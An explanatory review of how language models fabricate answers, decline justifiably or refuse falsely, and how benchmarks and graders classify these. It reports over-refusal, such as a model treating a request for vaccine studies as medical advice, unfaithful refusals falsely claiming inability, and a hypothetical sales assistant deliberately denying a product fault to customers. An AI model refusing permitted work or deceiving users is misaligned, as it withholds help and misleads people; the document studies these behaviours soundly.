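# Fabrication, justified refusal and false refusal in language models, and how test design decides which of them can be seen

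## What can a language model do with a question it may not be able to answer?

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and then generates new text. It cannot answer some factual questions, either because its training text barely covered the fact or because the question has no answer. The model may then decline, or it may produce something that looks just like an answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to give the day and month only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

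The dates contradict one another, so at least two were wrong. The prompt allowed the model to give no date, and "I don't know" would have been a better reply. But a model that said "I don't know" to every question about a birthday would be useless, because it would also withhold the dates it can recall. Describing how a model behaves when it may not know the answer therefore requires looking at its answers and refusals together.

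### The grid of behaviours

Two things about a reply matter most: whether the model could have answered the question correctly, and whether it answered or declined.

| | The model answers | The model declines |
|---|---|---|
| It could have answered correctly | Correct answer, or occasionally a slip | False refusal |
| It could not have answered correctly | Guess: a fabrication if false and stated as fact, a lucky guess if right | Justified refusal |

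A question about a birthday can lead to a correct answer, a false refusal, a justified refusal or a fabrication. Kalai and colleagues note that Einstein's birthday appears many times in training text and that large models seldom err on such facts, whereas an ordinary person's birthday may appear only once, perhaps in an obituary. A model that replies "14 March" for Einstein gives a correct answer. If the same model replies "I don't know" but produces the date whenever someone insists, that is a false refusal. If a model is asked for Kalai's birthday and lacks the date, "I don't know" is a justified refusal. "3 July" is a fabrication, which is a specific false answer stated as fact with no adequate basis.

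In this scheme, a refusal is any reply that declines to give the answer, whatever the reason. An abstention is a refusal made because the model does not know or cannot tell. Models also refuse requests that look dangerous or involve private matters, and these refusals can be right even when the model has the answer. A refusal is false only if the model was both able and allowed to answer.

The rows of the grid are harder to establish than the columns. Anyone can see whether a reply contains a date, but a single reply does not show whether the model could have produced the right one, so researchers usually ask the same question many times. *Refine Knowledge of Large Language Models via Adaptive Contrastive Learning* (2025) sorts questions by the share of tries the model gets right, using two thresholds. The model counts as knowing the answer above the upper threshold and as not knowing it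 below the lower one. Between them are questions for which the model "does not know that it knows". Whether a model "could have answered correctly" therefore depends on where researchers set the cutoff on a continuous scale, and a model that gets a date right in six tries out of ten may fall in either row.

### The lucky guess

If DeepSeek-V3 had guessed Kalai's birthday correctly by chance, the answer would have been true and therefore not a fabrication, but the model would have had no more basis for it than for 3 July. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, puts the chance of such a guess being right at 1 in 365. Over 10,000 birthdays that a model does not know, blind guessing would produce about 27 right answers and some 9,970 wrong ones. Lucky guesses hardly matter at that rate, but they matter a great deal on true-or-false questions,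 where half of all blind guesses are right.

Labels based only on whether a reply is true group lucky guesses with knowledge, but some researchers separate the two. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of facts that models hold without expressing them, classifies answers by both whether the model knows the answer and whether its reply is correct. A lucky guess is "Unknown and Correct", and a slip is "Known and Wrong". The study trains its probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal state) only on the two "known" categories, because a correct answer that the model does not recognise as correct would be a misleading training example. *ComparisonQA* (2024) uses the model's uncertainty instead. When an unsure model still picks the correct option, the paper suggests that the model has a vague memory of the fact or that the question's wording gives the answer away. It treats the model as clearly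 having the knowledge only when it is confident and correct, and as clearly lacking it only when it is unsure and wrong.

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey, has no category for a lucky guess. It classifies responses by whether the model should have answered or abstained, and by whether it answered correctly, answered incorrectly or abstained. Of the six possible combinations, it includes only five, leaving out a correct answer when the model should have abstained. This works for questions that have no answer, but less well for the survey's other reason to abstain, a model's lack of confidence in its own output, because an unsure model will sometimes be right.

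### What a benchmark item consists of

Most of what people know about these behaviours comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that researchers put to many models in the same way. Each item in a benchmark has a question, a set of permitted replies, a reference answer, a grader that compares the reply with the reference, and a rule that turns the grader's verdict into a score.

Kalai and colleagues define a test item as a tuple (c, R, A, g), where c is the prompt, R the set of plausible replies, A the subset of R that consists of abstentions, and g the grader, which assigns a number to each reply. The model has access to c, R and A but not to the correct answer. The grader is binary if it scores every reply 1 or 0 and every abstention 0. If a test's designers leave A empty, they will record no abstentions from any model, so they can't learn anything about a particular model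 from that count.

The replies a task permits can limit how a model declines to answer. *PhantomFill* (2026) has models fill in structured forms that include fields with no answer. One version of the task gives the model an accepted way to leave such a field unresolved. Another version doesn't, so the model can decline only by breaking the format, which the software that receives the form cannot distinguish from a malfunction.

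The grader can matter just as much, because it may mark a justified refusal as an error. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built on Japanese medical licensing exams, includes a check that removes the images its questions refer to. A small fraction of replies from the GPT-5 family then contain an empty answer and a note that the figure is missing. The paper calls this a "calibrated refusal", and its scorer marks it as incorrect because a licensing exam measures correct answers. That choice is defensible for an exam, but anyone who reads the errors as fabrications will count sensible refusals among them.

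### SimpleQA and its three grades

The best-known short form of the grid comes from *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. Human trainers wrote questions with a single answer that would not change over time, and supplied a web page as evidence. A second trainer answered each question independently, and the question was kept only if the two answers matched. Each question also had to be hard enough that at least one of four replies from OpenAI's own models was wrong. A third trainer then answered a random 1,000 of the finished questions, and from the disagreements the team estimated that about 3% of the benchmark's questions were faulty, while the rest have known answers.

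A prompted language model compares each reply with the reference answer and assigns one of three grades. One sample question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup.

- Correct: the reply fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it ("Wout Weghorst").
- Incorrect: the reply contradicts the reference answer in any way, even with a hedge ("Virgil van Dijk", or Weghorst together with a tentative van Dijk).
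- Not attempted: the reply does not fully give the reference answer and does not contradict it ("I don't know the answer to that question").

*Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) later adopted the same grades, as did *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned-up selection of 1,000 of the original questions. *Cortex* (2026) still uses them, and its "not attempted" grade explicitly includes replies too vague to make a factual claim.

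Each grade combines kinds of reply that the grid separates. "Correct" covers both knowledge and lucky guesses; Wei and colleagues' instructions to the grader allow guessing as long as the reply contains the full reference answer and nothing false. "Incorrect" covers fabrications, slips and wrong answers given with a warning. "Not attempted" covers both justified and false refusals.

In OpenAI's example from SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined 1%. OpenAI presents this as a case for caution, and the fall in errors is large, but the grades don't show how many of the refusals were justified. Anywhere from none to all of the 52 points could be false refusals. If gpt-5-thinking-mini had answered every question and scored about 24%, like o4-mini, only about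 2 of those points would be false refusals. However, this estimate assumes that the two models would perform alike.

Some evidence suggests that the share of refusals that are false is not always negligible. *FactBench* (2024) manually inspected refusals by Gemini 1.5 Pro and found that a quarter gave no valid reason. In one case, the model had treated a request for studies on the interval between COVID vaccine doses as a request for medical advice. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) finds that when a model replied "unsure", the correct answer was often among its two or three highest-ranked candidates. This is limited evidence of false refusal, because a model with the right answer in third place might well have given a wrong one if pressed, in which case its refusal was justified.

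Refusals can also contain falsehoods, which neither the three grades nor the simple grid can capture. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) studies models that look up values with software tools, and it labels the reason for a refusal separately. If a bank lookup returns garbage, "the account service returned an unreadable value" is an honest report. The paper calls "I am not able to access account balances" an unfaithful refusal, because the model has that ability and the lookup failed for another reason. Haas and colleagues give a milder example, in which a model was asked how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department. It replied that the show does not state an exact number, but the reference answer is seven. When the original SimpleQA grader was run repeatedly on replies of this kind, it gave inconsistent verdicts on whether they were attempts at all.

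Even the wording of the grading instructions can change a reply's grade. When asked for the names of Barack Obama's children, a model might list three possible pairs, one of them right. This reply is "incorrect" under the 2024 instructions, but "not attempted" under Haas and colleagues' revision unless it settles on one pair. Kalai and colleagues concede that correct, incorrect and "I don't know" are an incomplete set of categories, a "false trichotomy", but they prefer it to a right-or-wrong split because it at least includes "I don't know".

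### Names for the same behaviours

"Fabrication", "justified refusal" and "false refusal" are working labels, since there is no standard vocabulary and papers on the same behaviours use many other terms. "Hallucination" is by far the most common word for a fabrication, although researchers disagree about which errors it covers. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) turns answerable questions into defective ones and counts "false refusals" and "missed refusals" (answers to questions that called for a refusal). *Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses both "overrefusal" and "false refusal".

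| Behaviour | Name in the literature | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Hallucination | Kalai and colleagues; OpenAI |
| Refusal of any kind | Abstention | Wen and colleagues |
| Refusal of any kind, or a vague reply | Not attempted | Wei and colleagues; *Cortex* |
| Justified refusal | Correct refusal | *Stick to What You Know* |
| Justified refusal with a true reason | Honest report | *Fabrication After Tool Failure* |
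| False refusal | Over-abstention | Wen and colleagues |
| False refusal | Overrefusal | *Stick to What You Know* |
| Answer where a refusal was due | Missed refusal | Muhamed and colleagues |

These equivalences are rough. A missed refusal is not always a fabrication, because the answer may include a warning or happen to be right. "Over-refusal" often describes a different problem. *FalseReject* (2025) uses it to mean that a model refuses a harmless request on safety grounds, regardless of whether it knows the answer.

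Rates with the same name can have different denominators. The survey by Wen and colleagues defines the "abstention rate" as the share of all questions that a model declines. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same term for the share it declines among questions that require abstention. On a test where half the questions have no answer, a model that declines exactly those questions has an abstention rate of 50% by the first definition and 100% by the second.

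A model's "hallucination rate" can be higher than the share of questions it answers wrongly. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a collection of test results, lists Gemini 4 Argon as having the lowest hallucination rate on its AA-Omniscience test, at 4%. According to the newsletter karozieminski, the rate covers only replies that were not correct, and is the share of those in which the model "confabulated". By that definition, a model that answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, answered 10 wrongly and declined 30 would have a hallucination rate of 25% (10 of 40), although it answered only 10% of all the questions wrongly.

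## Which wrong answers count as fabrication?

A wrong answer is a fabrication only if the model had no adequate basis for it, and the answer seldom shows whether it had one. A grader who compares "3 July" with Kalai's real birthday can see that the date is wrong, but not whether the model invented it, copied it from a faulty web page or mixed up two people. Researchers have proposed several ways of sorting wrong answers, which they usually call "hallucinations". Most compare the answer with the text the user supplied, the facts of the world or the model's training text.

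### The source, the world and the training text

Whether a hallucination is intrinsic or extrinsic depends on how the reply compares with a source. Researchers often cite Maynez and colleagues' 2020 work on automatic summaries for this distinction. Suppose a news article reports that a company's profit fell by 5%. A summary that reports a 5% rise contradicts the article, so the error is intrinsic. If a summary adds that the chief executive resigned, which the article never mentions, the error is extrinsic because the article neither supports nor contradicts the claim.

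Anyone who has the article can check for both errors without knowing anything about the company. However, the chief executive may really have resigned, so a count of extrinsic hallucinations can include true statements. The distinction is also little help with a question like the one about Kalai's birthday, where every invented date is extrinsic because there is no document to contradict.

*Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* adopts two broader terms from a survey by Huang and colleagues. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instructions or the supplied context, and a factuality hallucination contradicts real-world facts. If a user asks for a translation of a sentence that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a translation that moves it to Paris is factually correct but unfaithful, while a literal translation is faithful even though it repeats the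 error. Intrinsic and extrinsic errors are both faithfulness hallucinations in this scheme because both concern the supplied context. An invented birthday is a factuality hallucination, and so is any other false statement about the world, including a myth that appeared many times in the model's training data.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) object to this breadth in *HalluLens*, a hallucination benchmark. They define hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data or the user's input. They count a false answer that agrees with the training data as a factual error, but not as a hallucination. Their example concerns the latest Summer Olympics. If a model's training data ends in 2022 and a user asks in 2026 which city hosted the latest Games, "Tokyo" is false, because Paris hosted them in 2024, but it agrees with the training data.

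The practical reason to separate the two problems is that their remedies also differ. Bang and colleagues point out that a model that declines to answer when unsure hallucinates less but doesn't gain knowledge, whereas one that can look things up does. A test that mixes the two problems can't show which remedy worked.

Their definition is hard to apply, though. Outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial model's training text, so Bang and colleagues take their answerable questions from Wikipedia and assume that most advanced models were trained on it. Training text also contradicts itself. If it contains two birth dates for the same person, either date matches part of it, and it is unclear whether the definition counts either answer as fabrication.

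The old terms also change meaning. In *HalluLens*, Bang and colleagues use "extrinsic" for statements inconsistent with the training data, and "intrinsic" for statements that contradict the user's text or do not appear in it. The added resignation, previously extrinsic, therefore counts as intrinsic. Kalai and colleagues use "extrinsic" for hallucinations that contradict "the training data or external reality". This combines two standards that *HalluLens* separates. Four replies show how far the schemes differ.

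| Reply | Faithfulness and factuality | Consistency with training data or input | Fabrication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented birthday | Factuality hallucination | Extrinsic hallucination | Yes |
| A true fact that a summary adds to its source | Faithfulness hallucination | Intrinsic hallucination | No, because it is true |
| "Tokyo", from a model whose training text ends in 2022 | Factuality hallucination | Factual error only | No, because it was once right |
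| A myth that the training text repeats | Factuality hallucination | Factual error only | No, although its basis is poor |

Repeating a false source is a different fault from inventing a date, and only the invention shows that the model answered without anything to go on. The last verdict is still open to argument, since someone could say that a false source is never an adequate basis for an answer.

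### Telling fabrication from its neighbours

Searching a model's training text, or the web if that text is closed, can help distinguish a copied misconception from a fabrication. If a model answers that bats are blind, the search will turn up many people who wrote the same thing, but a search for an invented birthday should turn up nothing. Kalai and colleagues describe models copying errors from their training text as "garbage in, garbage out" and note that later training removes some of these errors. Because popular misconceptions can be traced to existing text, Bang and colleagues class TruthfulQA, a well-known set of questions that invite them, as mainly a test of factuality.

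To test whether a wrong answer reflects outdated knowledge, a grader can check whether it was correct when the model's training text ended, or somewhat earlier. "Tokyo" passes this check for a model trained up to 2022, but a city that has never hosted the Games fails it for every model.

Reasoning errors need a different test, because the model may have all the information it needs. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the word contains one D. They present this as an intrinsic hallucination, since the answer contradicts the prompt. The model had the facts it needed, but it processes text in chunks (here D, EEP, SEE and K), which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

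An error that disappears when a model works through the steps is a slip, but reasoning can't supply a birthday that the model never learned. The DeepSeek comparison is only indirect evidence, because V3 and R1 are different models and Kalai and colleagues have to assume that their training data were similar. A cleaner test would ask a single model the same question with and then without room to reason.

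A model can also misread a question and correctly answer a different one. In another example from Kalai and colleagues, a user asks about phones, meaning land lines, and the model replies about cellphones. The reply may be accurate for cellphones, which a grader can check. If misreading caused the error, rewording the question so that it has only one reading should also correct it, but clearer wording will not help if the model had no basis for any answer. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't handle this case, because it uses only the prompt and response, and neither shows which kind of phone the user meant.

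Deliberate falsehood is the kind of wrong answer that is hardest to separate from fabrication. *Behavioral and Strategic Deception in Large Language Models* places hallucinated facts and strategic deception in one taxonomy because both give people false beliefs, but distinguishes misleading outputs that are artefacts of training from those the model selected because they served some end. To show selection, a researcher would need to find that the model answers correctly in one setting but wrongly in another where the wrong answer is useful. For example, a model acting as a sales assistant might state a product's fault correctly to a technician but deny it to a customer. A fabricated answer, such as an invented birthday, should not depend on who benefits.

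Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) observe in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that terms such as "confabulation" and "fabrication" attribute a possible intention to language models, though researchers still dispute whether models have intentions. Here, "fabrication" is a working label that implies no intent.

### Asking the same question thirty times

Another way to find out whether an answer had a basis is to ask the model the same question repeatedly and compare its replies. Orgad and colleagues asked a model each trivia question from the TriviaQA dataset 30 times, with settings that let the replies vary, and sorted the results by pattern.

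| Pattern | Rule over 30 replies |
|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | The model declines at least half the time |
| Consistently correct | At least half the replies are right |
| Consistently incorrect | The same wrong answer makes up at least half the replies |
| Two competing answers | A right and a wrong answer each appear at least 5 times, and their counts differ by 5 or less |
| Many answers | The model gives more than 10 different answers |

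These patterns, which overlap a little, cover 96% of the errors that the small open model Mistral-7b-instruct made on TriviaQA.

Suppose a model says the capital of Connecticut is New Haven, when it is Hartford. If the model says "Hartford" in 27 of 30 tries, "New Haven" was a slip, and the model could have answered correctly. If it says "New Haven" nearly every time, it has a stable false answer. If it names a dozen cities, it is guessing. A benchmark with only one try per question can't distinguish these cases, because the single reply is the same in all three. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai, which looks like the start of the "many answers" pattern, although three tries are too few to apply the rule.

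The "consistently incorrect" pattern is the least informative about fabrication. A model may repeat a wrong answer because its training text contained it, because the answer used to be true, or because the model invents the same plausible answer each time. To find out which, a researcher still has to search for a source. Orgad and colleagues separate cases in which the correct answer never appeared from those in which it appeared at least once, but one correct reply in 30 is weak evidence of knowledge, especially if there are few plausible answers.

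Their work also complicates what it means for a model to have "known" an answer. They trained probes to predict the pattern from the model's internal state during a single reply. The probes recognised scattered guessing much more easily than a stable error. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.84 to 0.90 for "many answers", depending on the model, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for "consistently incorrect".

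Orgad and colleagues also used a probe trained to detect errors to choose one of the 30 replies. Accuracy hardly improved on questions that the model mostly got right, but sometimes rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on questions where its answers were mostly wrong, split between competing options or widely varied. They conclude that a model can encode the right answer and still produce a wrong one. They suggest that mechanisms favouring likely text may override those favouring true text, which would explain such errors without any intent to deceive.

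On that evidence, some wrong answers that look like fabrications come from a model that held the right answer in some form. But the probe was trained on examples that researchers had marked right or wrong, and it worked on answers the model had already generated, so the model may not have been able to use the same information to answer correctly by itself. Probes also require access to a model's internal state, and those in this study transferred poorly between tasks that need different skills. Repeated sampling only requires asking the model again, so it is the more practical test. The study used small models from 2023 and 2024, and the gap may be larger or smaller in current systems.

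Orgad and colleagues treat refusals as errors, but left them out of the data for error detection because they "can easily be classified as incorrect". TriviaQA's questions have answers, but the "refuses to answer" pattern doesn't show whether the model could have given them. The pattern covers both a model that declines 16 times and answers correctly 14 times and one that declines every time.

### Building categories from observed failures

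Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, start from replies that benchmarks have marked wrong rather than from a definition of hallucination. Their method, ErrorMap, sorts these replies. A language model receives the question, the failed reply, any reference answer and, where available, correct replies from other models. It lists what a correct solution requires, checks the failed reply against that list, and writes a short label for the first major error it finds. A language model then groups the labels into categories, revises the categories as it processes more labels, and assigns each failure to one of them. It can repeat the process within a category to create subcategories.

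ErrorAtlas is a fixed set of 17 error categories, produced by applying this method to about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets. None of the categories is called fabrication or hallucination. Invented facts fall under "Factual Error", the 11th most frequent category, which covers "inaccurate or fabricated" information and so groups an invented birthday with a myth and an outdated figure. Several related errors have their own categories, including "Logical Reasoning Error" (the most frequent), "Computation Error" and "Specification Misinterpretation". "Answer Selection Error" includes cases in which a model works out the solution but picks the wrong option.

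Refusals also have a category, "Inappropriate Refusal", in 14th place. It covers unjustified or overly restrictive refusals, and no category covers justified ones. Under binary grading, a justified refusal can enter ErrorMap as a failure. The analyst may then see correct replies from other models, which show that the question can be answered but not that this model could answer it. The justified refusal could easily be classed as inappropriate.

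Frequencies in ErrorAtlas also depend on the choice of datasets, which include much mathematics, code and work with tables. The distribution is different on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam across many subjects. Its creators examined GPT-4o's errors by hand and attributed 39% to reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge, 12% to calculation and 4% to misunderstanding the question. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report that ErrorMap produced a similar distribution. The errors from missing knowledge, roughly a third of the total, are the obvious candidates for answers without a basis.

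The method works well for comparing the kinds of error different models make, but less well for establishing why a particular reply was wrong. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report that the categories cover 95.2% of the failures. A second model preferred the assigned category 92% of the time, but the alternative was chosen at random, so guessing would have scored 50%. They also chose tasks with interpretable replies, because many classification tasks produce only a label. Multiple-choice questions have the same problem, since if a model replies only "C", neither a person nor an analyst model can tell whether it guessed, reasoned badly or misread the question.

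### A word without a stable definition

Some researchers doubt that "hallucination" is defined well enough to be counted. Kees van Deemter's *The pitfalls of defining hallucination* (2024) is a standard reference for this objection. One difficulty is that a reply may contain several vague claims, with no obvious way to label the reply as a whole. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, adds that a yes-or-no label hides differences in harm. Wrongly reporting in a summary of a medical consultation that the patient was vomiting could affect treatment, while the same error about the patient's wife probably would not.

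Definitions in use support the objection. Orgad and colleagues cite a count of 31 frameworks for hallucination and adopt a definition that includes every error a model makes, even bias and failures of common sense. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) applies the word to fluent output that is factually incorrect, unsupported or unfaithful to the context. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* also includes logically inconsistent output. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, of which 40 are inventions, 40 repeat myths from its training text and 20 are out of date. It hallucinated 100 times by Orgad and colleagues' definition, but 40 times by the definition in *HalluLens*, which counts only the inventions.

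Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their work, reply that they "side-step these definitional tangles" by analysing an abstract set of errors. They argue that a theory of image classification can apply to photographs of dogs and cats even if no one has decided how to classify a photograph that contains both.

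Their framework begins with a finite set of plausible texts and divides it into errors, E, and valid texts, V. Valid texts may include "I don't know". The model's error rate, err, is the probability that it generates a text from E. Kalai and colleagues then turn the model into a classifier that judges whether a text is valid. Half of the texts it judges are valid ones from the training distribution, and half are errors drawn at random from E. The classifier accepts a text if the model would generate it with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If err_iiv is the share of texts that it misjudges, then:

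err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ is small if the model is calibrated, in the limited sense that it gives the accepted texts about the same total probability as the training distribution does. The factor of 2 comes from comparing the classifier's misclassification rate with the rate at which the model generates errors. Each error that the classifier wrongly accepts adds 1/(2|E|) to the misclassification rate, but the model generates that error with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. Valid texts that the classifier wrongly rejects lead to the same factor. A calibrated model must give the rejected texts about as much total probability as the training distribution does, but the valid texts among them can have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, so the rest goes to errors.

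The result holds wherever the line between E and V falls, and it connects different errors to different causes. Birthdays have no pattern to learn, so if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts before any further training. Letter counting follows a pattern, but a model that reads text in chunks represents it badly. Models also often invent book and article references, which is harder to explain because publications tend to appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that poor representation may cause these errors too.

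This is a good reply for a theory of why errors arise, but the proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, which removes one of the hardest cases. Kalai and colleagues point out that their bound therefore also covers hallucination defined as output that isn't grounded in the training data, because a false statement can't be grounded in text that is entirely true. Real training text contains myths and mistakes, and a model that repeats one is hallucinating if the term means making false statements, but not if it means producing ungrounded output.

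The theory also leaves whoever runs the test to decide which wrong answers count as fabrication. When Kalai and colleagues tested four models on SimpleQA, they used the share of incorrect responses as the hallucination rate, so an invented date, a repeated myth and a misread question all counted equally.

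## When is a refusal justified, and when is it false?

A refusal contains no answer to check against the truth, so researchers need other facts to judge it, such as whether the question has an answer or what the model would have said if it had not refused. Researchers rely on different facts, so the same refusal can count as justified in one study and false in another.

Suppose a user pastes in an article about Einstein's Nobel Prize and asks when he was born. The article doesn't give the date, and the model replies, "I can't tell." Without the article, the same model reliably answers "14 March 1879". Researchers use at least five standards to judge whether a refusal is justified, and this one is justified under some and false under others.

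| A refusal is justified if ... | Verdict on "I can't tell" |
|---|---|
| the question has no answer | False, because Einstein's birthday is on record |
| the supplied text lacks the answer | Justified |
| the model does not know the answer | False, because the model reliably gives the date |
| the model would have answered wrongly | False, unless it would have slipped this time |
| answering would do harm | False, because the date is public and harmless |

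The user's instructions may determine whether the refusal is justified. If the user said "Use only the article", the refusal is correct, but a user who just wanted the date gets no help from a model that could have supplied it. If the user gave no such instruction, the refusal is justified only if the researcher treats the article as the only permitted source.

### The standards in use

*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) distinguishes several reasons a question can lack an answer: nobody has settled it, it leaves out a necessary detail, its aim is unclear, it has a false premise, or it asks for a personal opinion. "Why did Einstein turn down his Nobel Prize?" has a false premise, because he accepted it. The paper argues that a model that answers such a question has answered a different one, for instance by inventing the missing detail, and that "knowledge gap" therefore describes the failure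 poorly.

Any model is justified in refusing these questions, however much it knows, so researchers can label them in advance. The labels can go out of date, though, because a question about next year's election will have an answer in two years. It is also less obvious what counts as a refusal. Under the grading instructions in *AbstentionBench* (2025), a benchmark of questions that models should decline, a model abstains if it says "I don't know" or points out a problem with the question. Replying that Einstein did accept the prize therefore counts as abstaining, although many users would call it the right answer.

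In other tests, whether a refusal is justified depends on whether the supplied text contains the answer. The survey by Wen and colleagues lists several, including SQuAD2, which pairs some questions with irrelevant passages, and MuSiQue, which removes the paragraphs that support the answer. A model may still remember the answer from elsewhere, but the survey's scheme would give it no credit for answering.

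The options in a multiple-choice question can determine whether a refusal is justified, just as a text can. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tests models on two versions of each question about Arctic science, both with an option to abstain. One version includes the right answer, and the other replaces it with another wrong one. Abstaining is a false refusal in the first version and the only correct reply in the second, even though the scientific paper behind the question answers it in both cases. Eight models answered both versions of 194 questions three times each, giving 9,312 replies. Comparing the versions shows whether a model responds to the options by abstaining more often when the right answer is missing, or is merely cautious and abstains equally often in both.

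The remaining standards concern the model or the consequences of answering. Some datasets use questions whose answers a model is unlikely to have learned. ElectionQA23, another dataset in the survey, contains questions about elections held in 2023 because the models it was built for had little or no training text about them. A refusal is justified when it comes from one of those models but may well be false when it comes from a model trained on text from 2025.

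Not knowing an answer is also different from getting it wrong. Suppose a model has no basis for answering any of 100 true-or-false questions and declines them all. Every refusal is justified if the standard is whether the model knew the answer, but about 50 are false if the standard is whether it would have been wrong, because blind guessing would have got about half the questions right. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) merges the two standards by defining "knowing" as the ability to give the correct answer.

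### Testing the query, the model's confidence and human values

Wen and colleagues combine most of these standards in a framework for deciding when a system should refuse. One function, a(x), scores how far anyone can answer the user's query, x, and another, h(x), scores how well the query fits human values such as safety, privacy and fairness. After the model drafts a response, y, a third function, c(x, y), scores the model's confidence in the draft, and a second version of h scores the query and draft together. All the scores run from 0 to 1, and the system's designer has to supply the functions.

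The scores determine a refusal value, r, where 1 means that the system refuses fully and 0 means that it returns the draft:

- If any score is 0, then r = 1.
- If every score is 1, then r = 0.
- Otherwise r = M(a, c, h), where M is a rule that the designer chooses, such as a weighted average or a threshold.

A value between 0 and 1 represents a partial refusal, such as a reply that disclaims knowledge and then offers a tentative answer.

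Kalai's birthday has an answer, so a is 1. If the model has no confidence in the date it drafts, c is 0 and the system refuses, whatever the other scores. Cases with intermediate scores are harder. If c is 0.6 and the other scores are 1, the system will answer if its designer requires confidence of 0.5 and refuse if the designer requires 0.75. Both results follow the framework, even though the model and the draft are the same.

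The framework describes how a system should decide whether to refuse, but a system can follow it and still make the wrong decision. For example, it can withhold a correct answer because the model was unsure of its draft. To evaluate refusals after the fact, the survey instead uses human labels that mark which questions should be refused. Refusing any other question counts as a false refusal, or over-abstention, whatever the model would have answered.

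The survey treats answers differently. Its formula for abstention recall, the share of due refusals that a model actually makes, is

recall = N5 / (N2 + N4 + N5)

Here N5 is the number of refusals of questions marked for refusal, N4 is the number of answers to those questions, and N2 is the number of wrong answers to ordinary questions. Because N2 is included, a wrong answer to an ordinary question counts as a missed refusal. If a model knows the answers to only 60 of 100 ordinary questions, it has over-abstained on 40% of the questions if it declines the other 40, and missed 40 refusals if it answers them wrongly. Both refusing these 40 questions and failing to refuse them therefore count as errors. The inconsistency disappears only if researchers label the questions separately for each model, according to what that model could have answered.

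### What would the model have answered?

To tell whether a refusal is false, a researcher has to find out what the model would have answered. The usual method is to ask again without allowing a refusal. Pan and colleagues first let the model answer or refuse, then repeat only the refused questions with instructions that require an answer. If the forced answer is correct, the model refused a question it could have got right. They use the results to calculate a Refusal Index, which measures how closely a model's refusals match its likely errors.

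A second pass that forced an answer would remove much of the doubt about whether gpt-5-thinking-mini was justified in declining 52% of SimpleQA questions in OpenAI's example. Blind guesses at names and dates are seldom right, so most of the correct forced answers would reflect some knowledge. This method would not work for questions that have no answer, because there is nothing to compare the forced reply with. Pan and colleagues had this problem with two datasets of defective questions, and had to mix them with ordinary questions to calculate their index.

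Lucky guesses are a much bigger problem when there are only two possible answers. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models logic problems whose conclusions were either true or false, with "Unknown" as an extra option. They then removed that option and reran the problems on which the models had chosen it. The models got about 66% right, compared with 50% for blind guessing. Ling and colleagues conclude that the abstentions reflected a bias rather than an inability to answer.

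That conclusion holds for only some of the problems. Suppose that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, and that k is the share of the declined problems it knows. Then:

k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.66

This gives k = 0.32. On this assumption, the model knew the answer in 32% of the abstentions, and when forced to answer the rest, it guessed correctly in 34% of the abstentions and wrongly in 34%. The false refusal rate is 66% if a refusal counts as false whenever the forced answer is correct, but 32% if the model must also know the answer. The split is only a rough estimate, because a model can work out part of a logic problem and then guess with better than even odds.

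The forced answer may also differ from the one the model withheld. Removing the option to abstain changes the prompt, and a model that must answer may reason for longer or choose a different answer. Pan and colleagues also used settings that let replies vary, so another forced attempt could have produced another answer. To see whether the model has a stable answer, researchers could repeat the forced question many times, as Orgad and colleagues did with trivia questions. This would still show only what the model does when forced to answer, not what it would have said in the original exchange.

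Asking a model why it refused doesn't reliably show whether the refusal was justified. Ling and colleagues asked the models whether each abstention was due to their own inability or to the problem being objectively unanswerable. The models chose "unanswerable" in 94.6% to 100% of cases, although every problem had a correct answer.

### "Cannot" and "should not"

Forcing a model to answer is a sensible check when it declined for lack of knowledge. The check is much less useful when the model declined because the answer could help someone build a weapon, since a correct answer would show only that the model had the information. Researchers therefore need to know what kind of refusal they are judging.

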